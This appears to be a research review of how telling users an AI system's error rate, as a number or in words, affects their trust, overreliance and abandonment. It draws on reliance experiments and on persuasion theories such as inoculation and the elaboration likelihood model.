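# Telling users an AI system's error rate in advance: effects on trust, overreliance and abandonment, in numbers and in words

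## Error rates, trust and reliance

Language models answer questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. Many users accept false answers, while others see a system fail and stop using it, sometimes in favour of a worse adviser. Advance disclosure is a proposed remedy for both problems. Somebody, usually the developer, tells users how often the system errs before they have seen it fail, either with a number ("wrong 20% of the time") or with a general remark ("it can make mistakes"). Either form might change users' trust or their willingness to keep using the system without making them better at catching errors. Users might trust the system less but catch no more of its mistakes, or they might keep using it after a failure because they expected one, but read its answers no more carefully.

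Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong solution. Two thirds could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the correct solution on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. When participants consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

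A general warning does not always prevent overreliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that their adviser "may not always be correct" and then had them discuss science and logic questions with a language model. Without feedback on the right answers, participants still switched to the view of a consistently wrong model 48% of the time. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat.

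*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a study of statistical forecasting, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, lists product abandonment as one result of misjudging what a generative system can do. However, in the interviews behind *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), even consequential errors made little difference to usage among people who felt that AI had increased their own agency.

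### What a disclosure can contain

The vaguest disclosure is a generic disclaimer, a short notice that the system can err, without giving a rate. An error rate is the share of a system's answers that are wrong on a stated set of tasks, and accuracy is the share that are right. Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that accompanies a single answer. For instance, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, showed participants a line reading "AI Confidence: 85%" beneath a recommendation. Such a figure is not strictly advance disclosure, because it arrives with the answer, but it is the obvious alternative to a rate for the whole system.

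An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it was measured on. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on two sets of dermatology questions. It answered 92.7% of multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks correctly (an error rate of 7.3%), but only 77.1% of open-ended questions about case reports published after its training data ended (an error rate of 22.9%). Some of the gap may come from the format, since only the multiple-choice questions gave the model options to choose from, and Chanda and colleagues decline to compare the two figures directly. Each figure also covers fewer than half of the questions in its set, because it includes only those for which a companion search system found enough evidence. A patient who asks a chatbot about a mole supplies neither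 a list of options nor a case report, so it is unclear which of the two rates, if either, the patient should be told.

Even if the developer has an error rate for exactly the right tasks, a user who knows that 20 answers in 100 are wrong does not know which 20. In principle, showing a confidence level with each answer can help the user decide which ones to check. Srinivasan and Thomason built a simulated assistant whose confidence varied from 50% to 95% between answers. Its answers were right about as often as the confidence implied, and 71% were right overall. A user who sees 55% beside one answer and 90% beside another has a reason to check the first that the overall accuracy alone would not give. This depends on calibration, the agreement between stated and actual accuracy. When the researchers made the assistant overconfident, it displayed confidence in the same range but was right only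 64% of the time.

### Measuring trust, reliance and abandonment

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire or a rating scale. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems.

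Reliance is commonly measured in two ways. The acceptance rate, or agreement fraction, is the share of the AI's answers that match the user's final answers. To measure the switch rate, researchers have participants answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason define it as the share of disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used some form of this two-answer procedure. They also point out that neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have, because both combine right and wrong AI answers. Researchers have to count the two separately to measure overreliance, which is accepting wrong answers, underreliance, which is rejecting right ones, and discrimination, which is the ability to accept the right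 and reject the wrong.

Published figures for overreliance are not always comparable. Some researchers count every wrong AI answer that a participant ends up agreeing with. Schemmer and colleagues object that this includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, so they count only cases in which the participant began with a different answer. Their objection applies to Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the harm the chatbot did. Overreliance is also harder to measure in open-ended work, because a draft or summary can be partly right. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) dealt with this by planting misinformation in a model's responses and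 measuring how far it influenced users' final submissions.

Trust predicts reliance. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. But people can also rely on an assistant they consider unreliable. In an experiment where participants learned the right answers, Jones and colleagues found that people who had dealt with an always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just switched to its answer on the last question. These participants had little confidence in their own answers to that question, which makes the switch less surprising, but a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed it.

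Abandonment means that someone stops using a system, or chooses an alternative, after seeing it fail, so researchers have to observe a later choice to measure it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants decided whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Willingness to pay is a finer measure. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool, and the average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

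### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user working alone gets 60% right on any subset of those questions. If the user knows the AI's accuracy rate, how should they use it?

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get 60% right. Accepting every answer yields 80 right. If the user instead accepts 80 answers at random, to match the system's 80% accuracy, and answers the other 20 unaided, the total falls to 76 on average: 64 from the accepted answers and 12 from the user's own. Each answer rejected at random replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 60% chance. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that if nobody can tell the errors from the correct answers, one should always follow whichever party is better on average.

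Overreliance can result from good judgement. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer, but doing so still counts as overreliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

Now take three users who accept some answers and not others, and who answer unaided whenever they set the AI's answer aside.

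| User | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final answers right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 95% | 90% | 79.6 |
| Cautious | 75% | 70% | 75.6 |
| Discerning | 95% | 50% | 84.4 |

The accepting user takes 76 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, and gets 3.6 of the remaining six questions right on average, for a total of 79.6. The cautious user sets aside 16 more right answers and four more wrong ones. Setting aside a right answer loses 0.4 of a point on average, because the user recovers it only 60% of the time, and setting aside a wrong one gains 0.6. The extra caution therefore loses 6.4 points and gains 2.4. The score is four points lower even though overreliance has fallen from 90% to 70%, and an experimenter who measured only overreliance would record a success. The discerning user sets aside eight more wrong answers than the accepting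 user and no more right ones, for a gain of 4.8.

The table's totals match those given by the formula for accuracy with AI advice in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), but they depend on two assumptions. The first is that users who reject an answer can only try the question alone. If they looked it up instead and were right 95% of the time, the cautious user would finish with 84.7 correct answers and the accepting user with 81.7. Blanket caution would then give the better result, but it would mean looking up 26 answers instead of six. The second assumption is that users do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right, which is probably too generous. *Beyond AI advice* examined cases in which a person and an AI disagreed and a second person had judged the same question without seeing the AI's answer. The second person was right 71% of the time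 when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. People tend to do worse on the questions the AI gets wrong, which would reduce the discerning user's gain.

### Threshold and discrimination

The contrast between cautious and discerning users is familiar from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers separate signals from noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) follows Green and Swets (1966) in distinguishing an observer's sensitivity from their response criterion. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who check AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues built on their work to describe people who take AI advice.

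Each AI answer gives the user some impression of how sound it is, and the user accepts the answer if that impression meets a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the user accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. Discrimination is how far apart the impressions of right and wrong answers lie. If they overlap completely, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. To tell them apart, the user needs something that bears on the particular answer, such as knowledge of the subject or a look at the source. Discrimination is usually measured as d′, the distance between the two average impressions in standard deviations. It is 0.36 for the accepting user, 0.15 for the cautious one and 1.64 for the discerning one, so the cautious user is no better than the accepting user at telling right answers from wrong ones.

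A system-wide error rate is the same for every answer, so by itself it can change only people's threshold for accepting answers. It could indirectly improve their discrimination between right and wrong answers by getting them to examine answers more closely. Theories of persuasion make relevant predictions about when people think a message through instead of relying on cues, and about inoculation, which pairs a warning with a weakened and refuted example.

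In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians answered first, then saw an AI's answer with its citations and could revise their own. When they judged that at least one citation supported the AI, they accepted 76.9% of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. They also abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 2 of 25 when they did not. Acceptance of good and bad advice rose together, which is close to a threshold shift, although these last counts are small and the physicians' judgements of support were not randomly assigned. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because the AI was right far more often than not.

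Whether people's threshold for accepting AI advice should go up or down depends on where they start. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted nearly everything once they had consulted the chatbot. Berger and colleagues found much more resistance in ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People who disagreed with the AI's advice adopted it in only 34% of cases when it was correct, and resisted it in 80% when it was wrong. A disclosure that made such people warier would do harm. On one of the tasks, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Participants would have done better on that task by accepting more of the AI's answers, even if they got no better at telling which ones were right.

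## What theories of persuasion predict about early disclosure

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how early warnings could prepare people for persuasive messages. A fluent wrong answer from a language model is, in effect, such a message. The best-known theory compares this preparation to a vaccine.

### How inoculation works

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, assumed that people avoid arguments against what they believe. As a result, they hold their beliefs confidently but have no practice defending them, much as a person raised in a germ-free environment has no immunity. Inoculation is meant to give them that practice. People first learn that their belief is open to attack, which psychologists call threat, and then read weakened counterarguments and refutations of them. They should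 then resist a later, stronger attack, partly because they already have some answers and partly because the threat has led them to look for more. Threat can come from the counterarguments themselves or, as Fransen (2023) points out, from an explicit forewarning.

McGuire tested this on 168 students, using four health beliefs that hardly any of them disputed, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students read messages of about 600 words, which they were told were a test of analytic ability. A supportive message gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational message mentioned two arguments against it, such as that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and rebutted them. An attack developed two arguments against the belief at length, either the pair that the student had seen rebutted or a new pair. Students then rated their agreement on a 15-point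 scale. The average was 12.44 for beliefs they had read nothing about. The table shows the averages for beliefs that were attacked, where any supportive or refutational message came before the attack.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack used the rebutted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals | 12.16 | 9.96 |
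| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Rebuttals alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments they dealt with and none against new ones. Supporting arguments did little by themselves, but students who read both kinds of message resisted new arguments nearly as well as familiar ones. McGuire thought students learned from the rebuttals that their belief was vulnerable, which gave them a reason to take in supporting arguments they would otherwise have dismissed as obvious. In two earlier experiments, with two days or a week between defence and attack, rebuttals alone had also protected against new arguments. McGuire suspected that people need the time to think of supporting arguments for themselves.

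Among students who faced no attack, supporting arguments produced the strongest belief (13.48) and rebuttals the weakest (11.30). Yet supporting arguments gave the belief the least protection against a later attack. Researchers who measure trust only immediately after a disclosure could be misled in the same way. In half of the conditions with both a defence and an attack, McGuire gave the defence after the attack, and the order made no appreciable difference. This is evidence against the idea that disclosure has to come early, but it is weak evidence because everything took place within a single session.

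### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Most current research on inoculation is about misinformation, where it is called prebunking. In one of the largest field studies, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) ran a 19-second video as an Instagram advertisement. It warned viewers about emotional manipulation and showed them a mild example, a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying" cancer. One to ten days later, the researchers showed users another invented headline and asked them to identify the technique. In each group, 403 people answered, and 59.6% of those who had seen the video were right, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

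The gain of 21 percentage points is well above the 5% to 10% that Roozenbeek and colleagues found on YouTube in 2022, and it may be inflated. Only about 1% of users answered the poll, Instagram did not allow full randomisation, and users counted as treated only if they had watched at least half of the video. Different people probably answered after five months, so the later figures do not track individuals. The quiz also used only one headline, which was manipulative, so anybody who now saw emotional manipulation in every headline would have passed. The result could mean that users had become readier to call any headline manipulative as easily as it could mean that they had become better at telling which ones are. However, van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, who found that inoculation helped people recognise manipulation without making them unduly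 sceptical of credible content.

Five months is unusually long for the effect to last. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that it often wears off, and suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember than a broader one.

It is less clear how well the theory applies to beliefs that people already know are contested. McGuire expected supporting arguments to work better for such beliefs, because people don't need a threat to motivate them to defend them. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested inoculation on a controversial marketing issue and still found that refutation gave more protection than support. The belief that AI is reliable is probably closer to a contested belief than to a truism. Many users have already heard that chatbots make things up, so warning them about it may not cause much threat.

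### Forewarning, two-sided messages and stealing thunder

Plain forewarning means telling people that they will meet false or persuasive content. It can create a sense of threat, but it doesn't refute the content, so people have to find their own answers to it.

A two-sided message gives the cases for and against a position. Lumsdaine and Janis found in 1953 that two-sided messages made people more resistant to later counterpropaganda than one-sided ones did, and McGuire's experiment helps explain why. The refutation protects people against the arguments it answers, while the supporting arguments add protection against new ones. But a message can be two-sided without refuting anything. "This assistant answers medical questions in seconds and gets one in five wrong" gives a strength and a weakness but leaves the reader to weigh them.

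Stealing thunder means admitting a fault before somebody else reveals it, as when a lawyer mentions a client's old conviction before the prosecution can. It could work by making the speaker more credible. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, note that people may believe a speaker who seems to be arguing against their own interests, and so accept the message without examining it. A company that publishes an unflattering error rate might benefit in the same way. If users conclude that the company is honest and extend that judgement to its chatbot's answers, the disclosure will make them accept more answers, including wrong ones.

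### Whether an error rate counts as inoculation

A bare error rate, like a generic disclaimer, is forewarning rather than inoculation in McGuire's sense. Telling users that a system is "wrong 20% of the time" may create some threat, but it doesn't show them a wrong answer or help them recognise one. To inoculate users, a developer would have to show them something like a fluent answer that cites an invented article, and then explain that a search for the article finds nothing.

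*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes using inoculation to teach people about AI. Students would move from enthusiasm through disillusionment to calibrated judgement, and Komissarov argues that instruction alone cannot replace the middle stage, in which the AI's failures catch them out. The evidence so far is anecdotal and comes mainly from a course with 57 students, in which an AI system acted as a spoken co-instructor. When one student asked about a data analysis, the AI praised it extensively, although the design had a basic error that a fellow student saw immediately. After that, the student always asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking it for approval. There was no control group, and Komissarov describes the proposal as untested. Komissarov suggests a trial that would compare inoculation with ordinary instruction and with no instruction, and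 would test people again after a delay. According to Komissarov, a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder.

Komissarov classes the simple statement that AI systems hallucinate as a supportive defence, the kind that did little by itself in McGuire's experiment. This is only partly right, because the statement supports the belief that AI answers need checking, but for somebody who thinks the system is reliable, it is an attack on that belief. It is also much less detailed than McGuire's supportive messages, which developed two reasons at length.

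McGuire's results are also less encouraging for refutation than Komissarov suggests. Rebuttals worked better than supporting arguments only when the attack repeated the arguments already rebutted. A chatbot user seldom meets the same wrong answer twice, and rebuttals alone gave no protection against new arguments in the 1961 experiment. An inoculation against AI errors would therefore have to teach something general, such as the habit of looking up citations. Komissarov relies on another finding from Banas and Rains, that resistance extends to counterarguments the treatment never mentioned. However, an invented citation and a slip in arithmetic may have less in common than two arguments against the same belief.

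### Protecting users and protecting their trust

"Inoculating users" can mean protecting them from the AI's false statements, or protecting their trust in the AI so that they do not abandon a useful system the first time it gets something wrong. Each aim has its own version of McGuire's steps.

| | Protecting users from false answers | Protecting trust from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Belief to defend | What the user correctly believes | That the system is worth using |
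| Attack | A convincing wrong answer | An error that the user notices |
| Weakened attack | A sample wrong answer | A notice that some answers will be wrong |
| Refutation | How to spot the error | Why the system is useful despite its errors |
| Predicted effect on reliance | Users accept fewer wrong answers | Users accept more answers after a failure than they otherwise would |

A notice that gives an error rate and explains how to check an answer prepares users to resist the AI. If the notice gives the same rate but adds that people working alone make twice as many mistakes, it prepares users to forgive the AI's errors. The rate alone does neither, so the theory doesn't clearly predict whether reliance will rise or fall.

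Both effects could also occur together and cancel out in the overall acceptance rate. Suppose users who are told nothing accept 90% of answers until they notice an error, and 50% afterwards, while users who know the error rate accept 70% throughout. If the error comes halfway through the session, both groups accept 70% overall. An experimenter who looked only at the total would report that disclosure had no effect, when it had lowered acceptance by 20 points before the error and raised it by 20 points afterwards.

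### Careful thought and simple cues

Inoculation takes some effort because people have to follow a rebuttal and ideally think of others. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes when people make that effort. Elaboration is their word for careful thought about the information relevant to an issue, and it depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them personally, when they are responsible for the outcome, or when they have a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. Knowledge of the subject makes them more able to elaborate, and distraction makes them less able.

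In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people with enough motivation and ability take the central route, judging a message by the merits of its arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and go by a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to two students sitting a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from the material, while the other, who hasn't, reasons that "a" is seldom correct or that "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. The model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and are a better guide to behaviour.

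Under the elaboration likelihood model, an error rate could affect users in several ways. They might treat it as an argument, reasoning that if one answer in five is wrong, they should check the important ones. They might treat it as a cue, for example that the developer is honest or that the product is poor. Or it might lead them to read the system's later answers more carefully, which is the most likely of these to help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

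But closer reading will not always help. According to Petty and Cacioppo, a user who wants to check an answer but knows nothing about the subject will have to rely on cues, which with a chatbot might be a confident tone or a long list of references. The reading also has to be reasonably objective. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish objective scrutiny, which reveals both the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, from scrutiny that is biased in one direction. Users who expect errors may look for faults and think they have found them in correct answers too, in which case they will reject more correct and incorrect answers alike.

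Chaiken (1980) makes a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. People using systematic processing evaluate a message's arguments, while people using heuristic processing apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Rules save effort but are less reliable, so the theory predicts that people will think systematically when being right matters to them. The peripheral route is broader than heuristic processing because it also covers attitudes formed by associating something with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, without applying any rule.

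Chaiken tested the theory with an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep less or that the university should adopt a trimester system. The administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and gave either six arguments or two. Of the 183 students analysed, some expected to discuss the same topic at a later session and the others a different one. Six arguments were more persuasive than two for students who expected to discuss the same topic, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference to them. The other students moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale towards the likable administrator's position and 1.18 towards the unlikable one's, and the number of arguments had no significant effect on them.

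About ten days later, a caller posing as a campus pollster asked for the students' opinions again. Students who had expected to discuss the topic had hardly changed their views. Among the rest, the shift produced by the likable administrator had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65. These results fit the theory, but some of the support is weak. Chaiken's direct tests of whether expecting a discussion changed the effect of the arguments or of likability were not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 80 students, did find a significant interaction. Students for whom the topic had little relevance preferred one argument from a likable speaker to five from an unlikable one, while those for whom it was more relevant slightly preferred the five arguments.

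Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of the source. Students responded mainly to the arguments when the issue was personally relevant, and to the source when it was not. Slater (1996) cites a meta-analysis by Johnson and Eagly, which found that this pattern tended to appear when a topic had direct consequences for the reader, but not reliably when it touched on the reader's values.

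This implies that the effect of disclosure should depend on the stakes, because somebody asking a chatbot about a drug dose has more reason to think about its error rate than somebody settling a bet. If users think about the rate and revise their opinion of the system, the new opinion should last for some time after a single notice. If the notice only acts as a cue, its effect should fade unless the developer keeps repeating it.

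### Numbers as evidence and numbers as cues

Figures might encourage careful thought where vague words would not. "Wrong 20% of the time" lets users compare the system with a colleague or with themselves, whereas "It can make mistakes" is true of any source of information. *Should Advertisers Use Number‐Based Copy in Print Advertisements?* describes an experiment in which readers judged an advertisement with numbers more informative than a similar one without, though people can consider a figure informative without thinking about what it means.

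The opposite prediction is that figures act as a cue. A precise number looks scientific, so readers may assume that its source is an expert and not examine the message further. Yalch and Elmore-Yalch (1984) took up this question in consumer research in *The Effect of Numbers on the Route to Persuasion*. An experiment could separate the two predictions by having an expert and a layperson deliver the same message, with and without numbers. Adding numbers should increase the expert's advantage if they make people rely on cues, but reduce it and make the quality of the arguments count for more if they make people think. Artz and Tybout (1999), in *The Moderating Impact of Quantitative Information*, also examined how numbers alter the effect of a source's credibility. With AI, the developer is usually the source of the error rate. Users may regard the developer as both an expert on the system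 and a company with something to sell, so it is hard to predict what kind of cue the figure would be.

Numbers might also have little effect because people find them difficult. Zou (2024), in *The Roles of Processing Difficulty and Numeracy*, notes research suggesting that people use numbers less than stories, possibly because numbers take more mental effort. About half of Americans lack the minimal skills needed to use numbers in printed material, according to national survey data that Sagara (2009) cites in *Consumer Understanding and Use of Numeric Information in Product Claims*.

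Sagara ran five experiments on figures in product claims. People accepted verbal versions of a claim that distorted the original number, an effect Sagara calls the illusion of numeric truth. For example, they judged it true that "most consumers" preferred a product when the original figure was 30%. Less numerate people were especially prone to this. Sagara's explanation is that people recognise the rest of the sentence and neglect the number. Sagara did not find that figures make claims more believable, although the effect's name can suggest this. A less numerate user who reads that an assistant is wrong 20% of the time might later agree that it is "usually wrong" or "hardly ever wrong". Less numerate participants became more sensitive to numbers when Sagara encouraged them to process the figures more systematically, as the dual-process theories would predict.

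Even people who notice a figure may ignore its size. Yu (2025), in *Consumer Inferences and Heuristics Under Incomplete Information*, reports seven preregistered studies of choices in which only one product had a figure, such as a milk carton labelled "8g protein per serving" beside one with no protein label. People favoured the product with the figure when it measured something good, even if the amount was low, and marked it down when it measured something bad, even if the amount was low enough to be an advantage. An error rate measures something bad, so if Yu's result applies to AI systems, a developer that discloses an error rate of 5% could lose users to a less accurate competitor that discloses nothing.

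The effect weakened when Yu gave people factual information as a reference point. A developer could do the same by stating how often people, or comparable systems, get the same questions wrong. Under the elaboration likelihood model, this would help by increasing users' ability to evaluate the figure, because they cannot judge whether a 5% error rate is good or bad without a comparison.

Yu's other experiments suggest that format may also affect how serious people imagine the errors to be. People inferred that a problem was severe when a general statement in words described it as rare, but when they read specific numbers, they inferred that the more common problem was more severe. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, users told that one "rarely makes mistakes" might imagine serious mistakes, while users given an error rate would imagine worse mistakes the higher the rate was. The format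 would then influence their willingness to use the system even if both groups had the same idea of how often it errs.

### How to tell which route people took

If users who read "wrong 20% of the time" accept fewer wrong answers than users who read "it can make mistakes", the figure may have made them think. But they may instead have taken the presence of a number as a sign that the warning was serious, or 20% may be higher than the error rate they had imagined from the vaguer warning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need some evidence of how users reached their decisions.

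The standard way to test whether people think about a message or treat it as a cue is to vary the quality of its arguments. In a study of disclosure, researchers could tell some users that the error rate came from thousands of questions like their own, and others that it came from a dozen questions on an unrelated subject. People who think about the rate should give it more weight in the first case, while people who treat it as a cue should respond similarly in both. The study could also vary the rate itself, since users who react the same way to 5% and 30% are probably reacting to the presence of a number rather than its size. To test whether the notice makes people read later answers more closely, researchers could include sound and unsound reasoning in those answers and check whether users who received the notice are better at telling them apart.

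People who find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones have not necessarily thought carefully about the message. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, in *Current Research in Social Psychology*, point out that people may take good arguments as a sign that the source is an expert, and then trust the expert. Similarly, a user might see that an error rate comes from a large test, decide that the company is competent, and give no more thought to the errors.

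Thought listing gives a more direct view. Chaiken gave students three minutes to write down their thoughts about what the administrator had said, and two raters sorted these by whether they concerned the message or the speaker and whether they were favourable. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, opinion change correlated with the number of favourable thoughts about the message (r = 0.41) and the number of arguments remembered (r = 0.26). The correlations were 0.20 and 0.06 for the other students, who also spent less time reading. Some students may have made up their minds first and thought of reasons afterwards, so thought listing is more convincing when researchers have also varied the arguments.

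Researchers can also measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. If a disclosure works by prompting thought, people with more of this trait should pay more attention to the quality of the evidence behind it. But experimenters cannot assign the trait at random, and people who have more of it may also be more numerate or know more about AI.

The remaining test of whether users thought carefully about a notice is whether its effect persists, but this test is harder to apply to chatbots. The theories predict that an attitude based on careful thought will outlast one based on a cue, so a researcher might look for an effect ten days later, as Chaiken did. However, Petty and Cacioppo accept that cues can also produce lasting attitudes if people meet them often enough, and a disclaimer that appears in every conversation is such a cue. A lasting effect is therefore evidence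 of careful thought only if users saw the notice once, or if researchers compare equally frequent notices that differ in the quality of the evidence behind them.

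## Experiments that tell users a numerical accuracy or error rate

Persuasion theory does not settle whether a stated error rate makes people rely on a system more or less. In some experiments, giving people a figure increased their reliance, in others it reduced it, and in one large comparison it made no detectable difference. Much of this variation seems to depend on how accurate people expected the system to be and how accurate they thought they were themselves.

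### Stated accuracy from 60% to 95%

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three large experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the first, 1,994 people judged 40 real speed dates. For each, they read about a participant and the participant's impressions of the other person, and predicted whether the participant would want to see that person again. Then they saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and saw a reminder beside every prediction. The others received no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so the researchers could attribute any difference between the groups to the figure.

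People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. The effect was modest, with stated accuracy accounting for 3.6% of the variation in agreement with the model and 6.1% of the variation in switching to its answer. People told 60% were no more cautious than people given no figure, perhaps because they already expected about that accuracy. Paying half of the participants an extra $0.10 for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

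After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy then had a smaller effect, explaining 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% of the variation in switching. Even people who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that participants compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model.

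The other two experiments varied the model's score. Among 757 people who read a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%, the stated figure still had an effect after the model scored 100%, but not a detectable one after it scored 55%. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and their effect persisted even after a score of 55%. An inflated accuracy claim can therefore keep influencing people after they have seen evidence against it. These participants saw a single score for 20 predictions, which is clearer evidence than chatbot users usually get.

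Yin and colleagues did not analyze the model's right and wrong predictions separately, so the results do not show whether the stated accuracy affected people's ability to tell them apart. Nearly everyone did worse than the model, so most people would have scored higher by following it more.

### When a figure should change a decision

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) sets out a simple model of when disclosure should matter. In the model, *p*ᵢ is a person's own chance of being right, *p*ₑ is the accuracy they expect from the AI, and *p*ₐ is the AI's actual accuracy. Without a figure, someone who wants to be right should take the AI's answer when *p*ₑ is greater than *p*ᵢ. Once they know the AI's accuracy, they should take its answer when *p*ₐ is greater than *p*ᵢ. The figure therefore reverses their decision only if *p*ᵢ lies between *p*ₑ and *p*ₐ.

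Suppose you think you have a 50% chance of being right and expect the AI to be right 60% of the time, so you plan to take its answer. Learning that its accuracy is 40% should make you keep your own answer instead, while learning that it is 90% should change nothing. Someone who also expects 60% accuracy from the AI but is 75% sure of their own answer should switch to the AI's answer only if told the 90% figure. In a group of people with varying confidence, reliance should rise if the stated accuracy is above their expectations and fall if it is below.

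Bhattacharya and colleagues tested how telling people an AI's accuracy affects their use of its answers. They recruited 545 Americans and used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. Then they saw guesses by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and could keep their own answer or switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

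| AI accuracy | Switched to AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to AI, accuracy disclosed | Final answers right, hidden | Final answers right, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the person and the AI already agreed, so they are not comparable with those of Yin and colleagues. When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched to its answer about equally often regardless of its accuracy. On average, they expected it to be right on three transcripts in five. Disclosing the accuracy significantly reduced switching for the two weaker AIs, which were less accurate than people expected, but made no significant difference for the one that met their expectation.

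The benefit to accuracy is less clear. With the weakest adviser, people who did not know its accuracy got about 31% of their first guesses right and finished five percentage points lower. People who did know it started at about 25% and finished at about the same level. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented a loss, but both groups finished with about a quarter of their answers right, because the informed group happened to start lower. The results for the 40% adviser are better evidence of a benefit. The informed group finished six points higher than the uninformed group, although it had also started about two points higher.

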